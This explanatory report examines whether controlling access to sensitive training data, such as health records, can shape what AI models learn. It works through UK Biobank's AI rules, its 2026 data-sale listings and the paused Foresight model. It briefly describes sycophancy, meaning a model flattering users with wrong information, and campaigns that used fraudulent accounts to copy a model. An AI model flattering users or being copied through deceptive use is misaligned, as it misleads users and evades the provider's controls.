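# Gatekeeping access to sensitive training data as a way to shape model behavior

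## How control over data could become control over a model

Gatekeeping access to training data means deciding who may train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on a dataset, for what purpose and on what terms. Data custodians, the bodies that hold datasets and are responsible for who uses them, make these decisions. They include biobanks (which store biological samples and health records from volunteers), health services, research funders, publishers and governments.

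Most custodians control access to their data to protect the privacy of the people in it. Because a model gets its skills and habits largely from its training data, a custodian that can refuse access may also be able to influence what models can do and how they behave. But protecting privacy doesn't automatically control what a model learns. A health service could keep every patient anonymous and still give a developer everything a model needs to learn a new skill.

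### From a request to a released model

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts which patients will develop heart failure within five years, and asks a biobank for the blood tests and hospital records of 200,000 volunteers. Many custodians would put the team through roughly the following steps.

The team fills in an application that describes its members, its research question and the records it needs. The application goes to a data access committee, which approves or refuses requests to use a controlled dataset, usually project by project. Membership varies a good deal between committees. *Data Access Governance*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, says members' expertise may include familiarity with the scientific area and with privacy and security. At Genomics England, which runs a national research library of genomes, the committee is independent and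 includes participants.

If the committee approves, the university signs a data use agreement, a contract or license that sets what the recipient may do with the data and anything it makes from the data. The agreement will normally include purpose limitation, which lets the recipient use the data only for the purpose the custodian approved, in this case predicting heart failure. If the team later wanted to use the same records to price life insurance, it would have to apply again.

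Data custodians used to send approved researchers a copy of the data. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) describes a "decisive pivot" away from that practice and toward bringing analysts to the data. Analysts now work in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing system where approved researchers analyze data without taking it away. Some bodies call it a secure data environment. Researchers can try almost any method inside a TRE. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues note in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that the restrictions mostly start to matter when a model is about to leave the TRE.

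At that point the model reaches the airlock, the review that any file must pass before it leaves a TRE. Airlocks were developed for statistical tables, where a trained checker can spot a problem by eye. Ritchie and colleagues cite a table that reveals the death of the only female accountant in Cornwall to catch a new Covid variant. A model may be a file of millions of numbers that no person can read, and some types of model store training records directly, so checkers have to test it with simulated attacks. In a membership inference attack, the tester examines how the model responds to a person's record and guesses whether that record was in the training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a software package that runs such attacks before a model is released.

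This practice is new. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) cite an interview study of twenty such environments that found no guidelines or mature tools for assessing models. They also warn that an attack may fail only because it was weak. A test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand will flag about one by chance in a check of 1,000 training records, so a handful of real leaks would not stand out.

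Many custodians organize these steps with the Five Safes, a framework from 2003. They consider whether the project is an appropriate and lawful use of the data, whether they can trust the researchers, how much the data could disclose about individuals, whether the setting limits misuse and mistakes, and whether the outputs could identify anyone. They judge the answers together, because strong control in one area can make up for weak control in another. The Five Safes website compares three arrangements. When anyone may download a file, all the protection has to come from anonymizing the data. A TRE tightly controls the other four areas, so it can hold very detailed records. A licensed download falls between the two, because the custodian has to allow for researchers being "sometimes careless or forgetful."

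In this framework, the question about projects is the natural place to ask what a finished model will do in the world. The airlock is a poor place for it, at least when reviewers look only for disclosure. Brännvall and colleagues explain a comparison from the draft guidelines on anonymization that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published in July 2026. The tester compares the results from the full data with the results there would have been without one person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well both ways, it rests on the population at large, and the guidelines accept it. If the heart-failure model has learned a general relation between a blood marker and later disease, that relation passes because it doesn't depend on any single volunteer's records. Privacy review is designed to let through this kind of general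 knowledge, which accounts for most of a model's capability.

Some airlocks check more than privacy. The team at Genomics England, for example, also checks whether a request to take something out fits the original study proposal.

### What a model keeps from its data

The heart-failure model starts as a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a number called a weight. The training program feeds in a volunteer's record, compares the model's prediction with what happened to that person, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for the large models behind chatbots. When training ends, the weights together determine what the model does, and it can run without the records.

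Models vary in how much of their training data they retain in their weights. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the few coefficients of a linear regression are computed directly from summary statistics, while a large model has billions of weights, enough to retain details of individual records.

Developers train large models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses an immense number of examples from across the internet. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller dataset, and Bengio and colleagues give a collection of radiological images as an example. A custodian could restrict access to data for either stage, though a hospital archive seems much more likely to matter for fine-tuning.

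Training can give a model both capabilities, which are what it can do when someone tries to get it to, and dispositions, which are what it tends to do by default. The two are easy to confuse. Many researchers call dispositions "propensities", as does *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which makes the same distinction.

For the heart-failure model, ranking patients correctly by risk is a capability. If the model also leans toward "low risk" whenever a record is half empty, because the volunteers with few tests were mostly healthy, that tendency is a disposition. It would be worrying in a clinic that sees patients who avoid doctors. For a chatbot, writing working malware is a capability, while sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them wrong information, is a disposition.

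A model's capabilities and propensities can vary independently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared AI systems with similar capabilities and found that differences in propensities such as risk aversion predictably affected how well they did on tasks. A data custodian who hopes to shape models therefore needs to specify whether they want to change capabilities or propensities, since withholding a dataset might change one and not the other.

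### The custodian's decisions and two neighboring controls

The biobank in the example decided who gets the data, for what purpose, where they work on it, and what they may take out. All four decisions could affect how models behave. Refusing a developer keeps the data out of that developer's models, and approving only one purpose rules out training for others. The location matters because, in a secure environment of the kind Brännvall and colleagues describe, the operator sets the available computing power and users can't bring in outside data without permission. Those limits could prevent a team from training a very large model or from combining the biobank's records with other data.

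The decision about what may leave has the most lasting consequences. The team might take out summary tables, the model's weights, or synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates rather than being collected from the world. Or the model might stay where it is and answer outsiders' questions through a query service. Brännvall and colleagues stress that recipients can copy weights without limit and nobody can recall them, whereas a provider can withdraw a query service. A rival can still imitate the model by training on the service's answers. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of such campaigns, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

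An AI developer can also filter its own training set. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge before training starts. Like the custodian's gate, this data exclusion is an input-side control, which tries to shape a model through what goes into training. But the developer already has the material, so it can reverse its decision later. Its choice also affects only its own models, whereas a custodian's refusal affects every developer that has no other source.

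Limits on who may use a finished model apply only after training. A company can close accounts or block certain requests, but the capability is still there in the weights. If the company publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further, it loses most of those limits. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) see this as a reason to act earlier, because control over data can stop a model from acquiring a harmful capability before anyone has used the computing power to train it.

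### A simple measure of a gate's effect

How much does a gate change? Let B be a score for some behavior, which may be a capability or a disposition. Let D be the gated data and D′ the best substitute that a developer without D can find. B(D) and B(D′) are then the scores of otherwise identical models trained on each. Finally, let q be the share of developers who get D anyway, despite the gate. The effect of the gate on the average model is

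(1 − q) × [B(D) − B(D′)]

In an example with invented numbers, models trained on D score 80, models trained on the best substitute score 65, and 40 percent of developers get D despite the gate, so q = 0.4. Without the gate, every developer would use D and the average score would be 80. The gate makes 60 percent of developers use the substitute, which lowers the average by 0.6 × 15, or 9 points, to 71.

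Because the formula multiplies two terms, a gate achieves little if either term is small. If a better substitute yields 78, the effect drops to 1.2 points, and even strict enforcement can't make up the difference. If the substitute stays at 65 but 90 percent of developers get the data, the effect drops to 1.5 points.

The comparison is structured like the privacy test at the airlock, but it replaces the whole dataset instead of removing one person's records.

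Whether the 9-point difference is desirable depends on what B measures. If B is accuracy at predicting heart failure, restricting access has made the model worse at a useful medical task, but if B is skill at something dangerous, the restriction has made the world a bit safer. The same dataset may contribute to both abilities, so a custodian would have to work out the effect on each one separately.

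The average is also a very poor measure of harms that require only one model. It works better for harms that grow with the number of models, such as unfair scoring by many insurers. If a single developer gets D and publishes the weights, anyone can have a model that scores 80, and the gate has achieved almost nothing even though q is close to zero.

### When the effect is large

Controlling access to data has a large effect on a model's behavior only if the data matters to that behavior, substitutes are worse, few copies leak, and the terms of access still bind after a model is trained on the data.

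Few people dispute that training data affects what a model can do. As an extreme case, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model with trillions of weights trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Their evidence from real models is less direct. On a test of picking out objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) scored 81.7, and one with 3 billion scored 73.4. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so this mostly shows that size alone doesn't determine capability. It is harder to say whether one particular dataset matters, because models can also derive information they weren't trained on. Gupta and colleagues imagine a system that combines two entry-level textbooks, one in physics and one in chemistry, into instructions for a toy rocket that neither book contains. Withholding a rocket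 manual from that system would do little to stop it from producing the instructions.

Even an important dataset can have an equivalent elsewhere. If another country's biobank holds similar records on easier terms, the heart-failure team can go there, and the refusal only delays its work. Researchers have measured the gap between restricted data and its alternatives for a few kinds of data, including viral sequences in biological models and hazardous text in language models. Users can also supply new material without training a model on it, as Gupta and colleagues note, by pasting it into a prompt or connecting a database. Someone who holds a sensitive document may therefore not need a model that has trained on it.

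Whether copies escape depends heavily on where people work with the data. For a public file, q is 1 by definition. A licensed download puts a copy on every approved researcher's machine, and the custodian relies on each of them to guard it. A TRE should be better at preventing escapes, and official policy has moved toward this approach. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how government-funded holders should decide on access and provide it. The Health Research Authority (HRA) wrote in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that the guidance relies on secure data environments and controls on international access, and that it came after "recent concerns relating to UK Biobank data".

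A gate built for privacy looks weakest on the condition about terms, because a developer whom the custodian refused can instead obtain a model that someone else trained on the data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) warns that models trained on patients' data from clinical research could end up scoring insurance risks or screening job applicants. In one of its examples, psychiatric patients volunteer recordings to improve diagnosis, and a company that evaluates job interviews later acquires the resulting model, which detects depression from speech. The EU's data protection law contains a purpose limitation rule, but the law doesn't cover anonymous data, and a trained model may count as anonymous. So the more convincingly a reviewer at the airlock shows that a model doesn't reveal anyone's identity, the stronger the case that privacy law no longer restricts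 its use.

Technical limits used to partly restrict how developers could use sensitive data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) observes that a dataset labeled for seizures could only train models about seizures, which kept a model's use close to what participants had agreed to. Developers can train general-purpose models without such labels and before anyone has chosen an application.

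Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to extend purpose limitation to models, so that a developer could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the data was collected. A data custodian can already try to impose such limits by contract, provided the contract mentions the model. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) sets out a license that treats reusing a trained model, using its output and giving the model to third parties as separate rights. The right to give the model to third parties is especially important because the contract doesn't bind people who download the weights without signing it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has withheld this right in *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), which prohibits researchers from sharing generative models that they trained on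 human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories.

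## UK Biobank: access decisions, rules for trained models and the 2026 sale listings

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers it recruited between 2006 and 2010. The volunteers answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples and agreed to let the charity follow their medical records. The collection now also includes whole genome sequences, protein measurements and scans.

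UK Biobank publishes rules for AI models trained on its data, so readers can check whether a custodian that cares mainly about privacy also tries to control what models learn. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered some of the data for sale, and the resulting investigation showed how far copies had already spread.

### Who may use the data, and for what

The charity's Oversight Committee carried out that investigation. Its report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, sets out the criteria for access. Genuine researchers from universities, charities, governments and companies anywhere in the world may use the data for health-related research in the public interest. Their institution must have a track record of legitimate health research and must not operate from a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. Applicants summarize their research,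 confirm that it is health-related and in the public interest, and describe any new variables it will generate. The Access Committee refers some applications to ethics advisers or to a panel of participants.

Almost any model that predicts disease would seem to pass this test. The test is deliberately broad because the volunteers consented to use by academic and commercial researchers worldwide on equal terms. It also became easier to pass. In the early years, applicants received specific data to answer a question stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017 the Access Committee began to accept "hypothesis-generating" projects, which receive broad datasets to explore. The newer arrangement suits a team that wants to train a general model of human health much better than the old one did.

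Staff later compare a project's publications and patents with what the committee approved. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee acknowledges that some researchers have used data for other purposes, some of which wouldn't count as health research. Comparing papers with applications can catch some of this, but a model that a company uses internally would be harder to spot. The committee gives no figure for refused applications, so it is difficult to judge how much the test screens out.

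Two public disputes give some idea of where the limits lie. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that insurance consultancies and technology firms had used UK Biobank data to build tools that help insurers predict chronic disease. UK Biobank defended the access as health-related research. The following year *The Guardian* reported that members of a group promoting "race science" had claimed to hold UK Biobank data. The charity called the claims unfounded in *A message to our participants* (2024). Both complaints were largely about the purpose of using the data, so better anonymization would not have settled either. The insurance case is especially difficult for the access test, because predicting chronic disease is health research no matter who uses the prediction.

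Participants can withdraw if they object, but few do. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee counts 31 confirmed withdrawals after press coverage of insurers and 166 after coverage of researchers in China. After the 2026 listings, 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May, about one in 2,700 of those the charity could contact.

### What researchers may do with a trained model

UK Biobank's AI policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, begins with general standards. UK Biobank "strongly encourages" researchers to make their AI work safe, secure, transparent, fair and accountable, and to give people a way to contest it. These standards are the only part of the policy that deals with how a model behaves, and the policy doesn't require researchers to show that they have met them.

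A researcher who trains a model on participants' records owns its architecture (the design and software) and may license it to others. The researcher also owns the parameters, but must return them to UK Biobank as "derived variables," the same category as any other measure calculated from the data. UK Biobank can then offer them to other approved researchers. This rule tends to spread whatever a model has learned, so if one team trained a model with a worrying capability, any other approved team that asked for the parameters could get them.

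The researcher may also give the trained model to outsiders, but only after considering three possibilities:

- someone could use the model to retrieve copies of participants' records, in whole or in part
- someone could use it to generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- the model could otherwise give its users something comparable to working with the records themselves

If any of these is even possible, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as sharing the data and forbids it. The rule is strict, but the researcher who wants to share the model also decides whether it passes. The policy doesn't specify a method or a threshold for that decision, though simulated attacks would be the obvious way to check.

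If the heart-failure model from the earlier example returns only a risk score and reveals nothing about individual volunteers, it could well pass. The researcher could then license it to a life insurer, because the policy lets researchers share a passing model on whatever terms they reasonably see fit. The data use agreement limits use of the records to the approved research, but the AI policy doesn't apply that limit to the model.

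The last part of UK Biobank's policy bans researchers from feeding participants' records into publicly available generative models. The ban also covers doing so by accident, such as by posting records on a public website where a developer might collect them. This rule probably has the most influence on what models can do, because it keeps the records out of general-purpose chatbots if researchers obey it. But UK Biobank's stated reason is that people who haven't gone through its access process should not get the data. The binding rules are meant to protect the records or, in the case of returned parameters, to share results, and none of them depends on whether a model is dangerous, biased or useful.

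Delphi-2M is a good test case for these rules. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues presented it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They adapted the kind of network behind chatbots to take a person's past diagnoses as input instead of words and predict which illness will come next, and when. They trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing the weights. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models built for single diseases.

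Delphi-2M can also generate synthetic health histories. Read literally, the sharing rules should stop its creators from giving the trained model to outsiders, because the rules treat equivalent synthetic records the same as real ones. Approved researchers could still get the weights through UK Biobank once the team had returned them.

Shmatko and colleagues also found that the model had learned biases from its training data. For example, the records contain nobody who died young, because volunteers had to reach middle age to join UK Biobank. Diagnoses also came from sources with different gaps, and the model learned some of those patterns as if they were facts about disease. These biases resemble the tendency to rate half-empty records as low risk in the heart-failure example. A check for exposed records would miss them, and UK Biobank only encourages researchers to do the fairness review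 that might find them.

### The April 2026 listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, staff then looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, with names and other direct identifiers removed.

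One seller advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

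The committee couldn't fully explain the remaining listing. It included a screenshot of identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But the hospital contacted the seller and examined the dataset, which matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

Staff could trace these listings because the records carried identifiers that pointed to particular projects. A trained model normally wouldn't contain such identifiers, so if someone had trained a model on the exported records and sold that instead, UK Biobank would have found it much harder to trace.

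The data got out because UK Biobank's cloud analysis platform let researchers download their own results, and nobody checked what those files contained. The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but UK Biobank believes that the people involved modified participants' data and then exported it. The only safeguards against this were training and a written policy.

UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, but it met the requirement for safe outputs by reviewing researchers' publications, which come out long after the files have left. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, criticised this in March 2026, a month before the listings came to light. Its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described a TRE "seemingly without output checking" and pointed out that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

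UK Biobank knew about the problem too. It was already buying an automated airlock, and in 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks were in place. The organizations supplying those records used their control over access to push UK Biobank into tightening its rules.

UK Biobank told the government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba removed them. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to all users and stopped analyses that were still running. The same day, a minister told the House of Commons that the listings were "an unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data and promised new guidance on the control of research data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026).

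UK Biobank's Oversight Committee believes that nobody bought data through the listings, but it admits that it relied heavily on accounts from the institutions involved and had little chance to verify them. The independent expert who advised the committee found that none of UK Biobank's monitoring had picked up the listings, and that the charity might never have known about them without the tip-off. There may therefore have been more cases than the three known ones.

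### Copies that had already left

The stolen logins probably matter less for AI than the copies UK Biobank itself distributed. When it opened to researchers in 2012, as was then usual, it let approved teams download the data and relied on a contract that required them to delete it when their project ended.

In 2020 UK Biobank introduced the platform, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. Researchers could still download most other kinds of data. UK Biobank switched to "platform by default" in 2024, and by that August its engineers had blocked downloads of the remaining original files. By then, according to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies. About 3,000 of those projects were still running and could keep their copies. In April 2026 about 1,200 were left, and the last of their contracts run until April 2027.

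A contract that has ended doesn't guarantee that the copy is gone. The committee found that about 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion.

Another 200 or so institutions held exemptions from the 2024 restrictions. UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* lists needing more graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, than the platform can provide as one of the grounds. This gave teams training the most demanding models one of the better arguments for taking data off the platform. The Access Committee considered whether teams needed the data, who would see it, how they would secure it and what the work would cost, but it had no criterion about what the resulting model might do. UK Biobank never allowed exemptions for genome sequences, and it stopped taking new requests in May 2026.

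Some researchers have also published participants' data by accident when posting the analysis code that journals often require. UK Biobank now searches for such mistakes every day. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes a scan of code-sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which also hosts models. The scan looks for participant identifiers in current and past versions of files, and an AI system then checks whether real records are exposed. Researchers who break the rules risk a permanent ban. The policy also directs them to build synthetic data for these sites only from summary statistics or from simulations that don't use individual records.

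Sources disagree about how much UK Biobank data has leaked. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, counts hundreds of public leaks in the past year and argues that it is too late to recover data that has reached the open internet. medConfidential's *reply to smc exchange* (2026) claims that the detailed health service data, the questionnaires and the summaries of genomes and proteins have "all leaked". That may be true, and the listing for all 500,000 participants is consistent with it. But UK Biobank saw only a subset of those records in the screenshots, and hundreds of leaks could each contain a small part of the collection.

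Even the more cautious account weakens the case for shaping models by controlling access. A new airlock can't reduce q, the share of developers who get the data anyway, to zero for data that has already been downloaded, because the copies are already elsewhere. Someone with an old copy can train a model without an approved project or an output check, and can ignore the AI policy. This would breach their contract if they had signed one, but nothing would physically stop them.

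Deletion also has limits, because a team that deletes every record can still keep the model it trained on them. Under the AI policy, the parameters belong to the researcher. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model into reproducing participants' records. If so, some trained models are copies of the data, and an audit of data files alone would miss them.

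Access controls should work better for data that has never left UK Biobank, including the whole genome sequences and anything it has yet to collect or release. Old copies also lose some of their value for predicting disease, because they lack the diagnoses participants have received since. According to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), the next release should come in the first half of 2027.

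### Recommendations, guidance and objections

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations. Four concern the organization: faster warnings to the board, a way to contact all participants on the same day, an in-house security team, and a review of how much risk the board will accept. Two more call for an outside security review and an end-to-end review of the access process, including tougher sanctions. The other three call for UK Biobank to get old copies of the data deleted and audit the results, check everything that leaves the platform, and commission research on how easily someone could identify participants, including with newer AI models.

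The committee did not recommend checking what trained models can do. The review of the access process could cover this, but the committee described the review in terms of controls, legal compliance and sanctions.

On 2 July, the UK government published the guidance on human genomic data that the minister had promised. It refers data holders to existing cyber and personnel security requirements and lists issues to consider when someone applies from abroad. UK Biobank traced all three listings to hospitals in China, so controls on foreign access would have applied to them. But the immediate failures were shared logins and unchecked files, which could also happen at a British university.

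Some scientists want much tighter control. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre, Rocher recommends systems such as OpenSAFELY, which run researchers' code where the data is held. Rocher also disputes how anonymous the records are, citing reporting by *The Guardian* that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in leaked data. UK Biobank replies that it knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. Both claims can be true, because it may be possible to identify participants even if the charity knows of no such case.

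Others worry more about lost research. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, told the Science Media Centre that researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using the data. He argues that locking the data away is the only sure way to keep it safe, but that doing so would defeat its purpose and delay discoveries, a real harm that people rarely see.

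Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, has a more specific objection. Models that extract information from scans can take months to develop and run, even on graphics processors, and Thomas says this isn't feasible on the platform. Without exemptions, the work will stop. It is the clearest evidence in the episode that restricting access to data can change which models people build. The models at risk are useful medical ones, and the cause is a shortage of computing power rather than a judgment about their purpose. A better platform might help, and UK Biobank's procurement notice, *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*, includes plans for a replacement that takes account of newer technology.

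### Reopening the platform

Over the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive announced a phased reopening from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers they would be unable to download any results at first. Staff would begin checking a limited number of files by hand later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The Oversight Committee's more detailed timetable lists the automated checker for completion between April and June 2027. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank wants software to do most of it.

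According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, before the platform can reopen, outside experts must confirm that it is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied too. Institutions must also complete their training and annual reports and confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects. The deletion requirement gives institutions that still want access a strong reason to comply, but not those that already have all the data they need.

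The platform had not reopened by the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that an independent security company had found the platform secure, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) announces a 16 December event that is due to include an update on the "staged reopening" and on what researchers can take off the platform.

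While researchers can't export any results, they can't export trained weights either. This first stage therefore restricts new models more tightly than anything in the AI policy, although UK Biobank adopted it to stop leaks of records. The restriction will loosen once downloads resume, because the airlock will then screen outgoing files for participant-level data.

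## Foresight: a health model of 57 million people, paused over its purpose

Foresight is an AI model that researchers trained on the health records of about 57 million people in England. Records got out of UK Biobank, but there is no sign that any of Foresight's records or weights did. The dispute was about how the data was used. Family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of it for research on Covid-19, and the researchers used it to build a model that can predict thousands of medical events. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paused the project in June 2025, and it was still paused in late 2026.

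### What the model does

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight, which, like Delphi-2M, applies the kind of network behind chatbots to medical histories. They turned each patient's record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations, medicines and other events, along with the patient's age and the date. They then trained the model to predict the next code in a sequence. To forecast a patient's health, they give the model that patient's history and have it generate many possible futures. If 120 of 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12 percent.

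ZME Science reported that Foresight is based on Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. According to *Foresight*, slides by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025), the team used only Llama's architecture and started from random weights, so the model learned nothing from Meta's training text. Everything it learned about illness came from records that NHS England controlled, which gave NHS England unusually complete power over what the model could learn. The model is small, with 243 million parameters, and training took four days on eight graphics processors.

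Sources differ on the amount of data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, while Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion. An earlier poster, *Foresight-SDE* by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. The figures may describe different versions of the dataset.

The case for using so many records is that smaller datasets often contain too few people from minority groups or with rare diseases. NHS England also stresses that it removed direct identifiers from the records and that both the data and the trained model stay in its TRE. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but can't see the data, the model or its outputs.

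### How the project got its approval

During the pandemic, the health service began collecting coded records from GP practices for use only in Covid-19 planning and research. NHS England decides on requests to use such data, with advice from two groups. The Advisory Group for Data, made up of independent members and NHS England staff, reviews applications from researchers. The Profession Advisory Group represents GPs. Its members come from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and they sit with NHS England's guardian of patient confidentiality.

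Foresight used an agreement that NHS England had already made with a consortium called COVID-IMPACT-UK. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), brought the consortium together. The agreement's purpose was to study how health conditions affect Covid-19 and vice versa. The Advisory Group for Data's minutes for 12 June 2025, *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), name 16 universities as data controllers, the bodies legally responsible for deciding how and why personal data is used. They also list earlier reviews of the agreement by the Profession Advisory Group, in June 2020 and July 2021, and by the Advisory Group for Data, in February 2024.

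Once NHS England had accepted the agreement's overall purpose, the consortium approved individual projects itself. The fullest account is a complaint, medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), which quotes the consortium's procedures. Researchers sent proposals to an Approvals and Oversight Board, which took about a month on average to decide. The Data Science Centre then listed approved projects on its website. By medConfidential's count, more than 100 projects never went to the Advisory Group for Data individually.

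This made sense in 2020, as medConfidential accepts, because there was no time for a separate outside review of every urgent study. The weakness is that outside reviewers saw the general purpose, while the programme that wanted the data judged the particular projects. NHS England says members of the public took part in those approvals, but that isn't the same as review by the GPs whose records were involved.

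Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential, about two years after the GPs' last recorded review of the agreement. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found no sign that either advisory group had considered the project. The official record is consistent with that account. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) received an update on Foresight under "any other business" on 15 May 2025, a week after the public launch. Members heard that this use of data was "novel" and that NHS England was still working on the governance for such projects. One would expect a novel use of GP records to go to outside reviewers before training, so this update is the most damaging evidence against the umbrella, and it comes from the official record rather than a campaign group.

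### The objection and the pause

On 29 May 2025 the joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known their Covid-19 data was being used to train Foresight. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that she wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond its scope, in this case to train an AI programme."

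NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but defended the approval. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England said that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the data sharing agreement, and that NHS staff check all results before they leave the TRE. The GPs and NHS England can both be right, because the GPs' representatives reviewed the agreement before the model existed.

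By early June NHS England had also told the consortium that it could start no new projects under the agreement, and had sent the last eight proposals to the Advisory Group for Data. The group supported four and did not support the rest. Members mostly asked whether Covid-19 was central to the work. They supported a study of the pandemic's effect on stroke and dementia, even though it included better risk prediction models, and asked the researchers to focus on Covid-19. A majority opposed a study of emergency visits for dental problems because parts of it fell outside the permitted purpose, though two members would have supported it.

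medConfidential's complaint gets this result wrong, claiming that the group rejected a majority. It also says that the consortium had already approved all eight proposals. But the minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) from a week earlier describe them as still under review by the consortium. The split therefore shows that informed people disagree about what counts as Covid-19 research. It is weaker evidence that the consortium's own board had low standards.

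medConfidential sent its complaint to the ICO in July 2025. It argued that the project had breached purpose limitation and that the records were still personal data, because the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children could be enough to single her out. It also raised a point about who was in the training set. Patients can normally use a national opt-out to keep their records out of research, but NHS England did not apply the opt-out to pandemic work. If that is right, calling Foresight a Covid-19 project affected whose histories the model learned from, as well as what the researchers could do with it.

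It is hard to establish how the regulator, the ICO, responded. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, records that it withheld part of the information someone had requested about its correspondence with NHS England on Foresight. The only account of its conclusions is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. According to this post, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint, and it accepted NHS England's view that the project was about Covid-19. The post also says the ICO found that the project had broken NHS England's rules. These two statements are hard to reconcile without the decision itself, so neither is strong evidence of what the ICO concluded.

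In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. According to the passage medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full dataset, and had run initial evaluations, but had not yet asked to export the aggregate predictions. medConfidential concludes that the claims at the launch had no basis. That is partly fair, since NHS England's case study says Foresight "demonstrates" potential benefits, but no checked results had left the TRE to support that. However, much of the publicity was about what the model might do one day, and the team had already tried an earlier version in two hospital trusts, as NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) noted at the launch.

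medConfidential also says that the launch publicity barely mentioned the limit to Covid-19. At least some of the early coverage did mention it. Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* told readers in May 2025 that the pilot was restricted to Covid-19 research.

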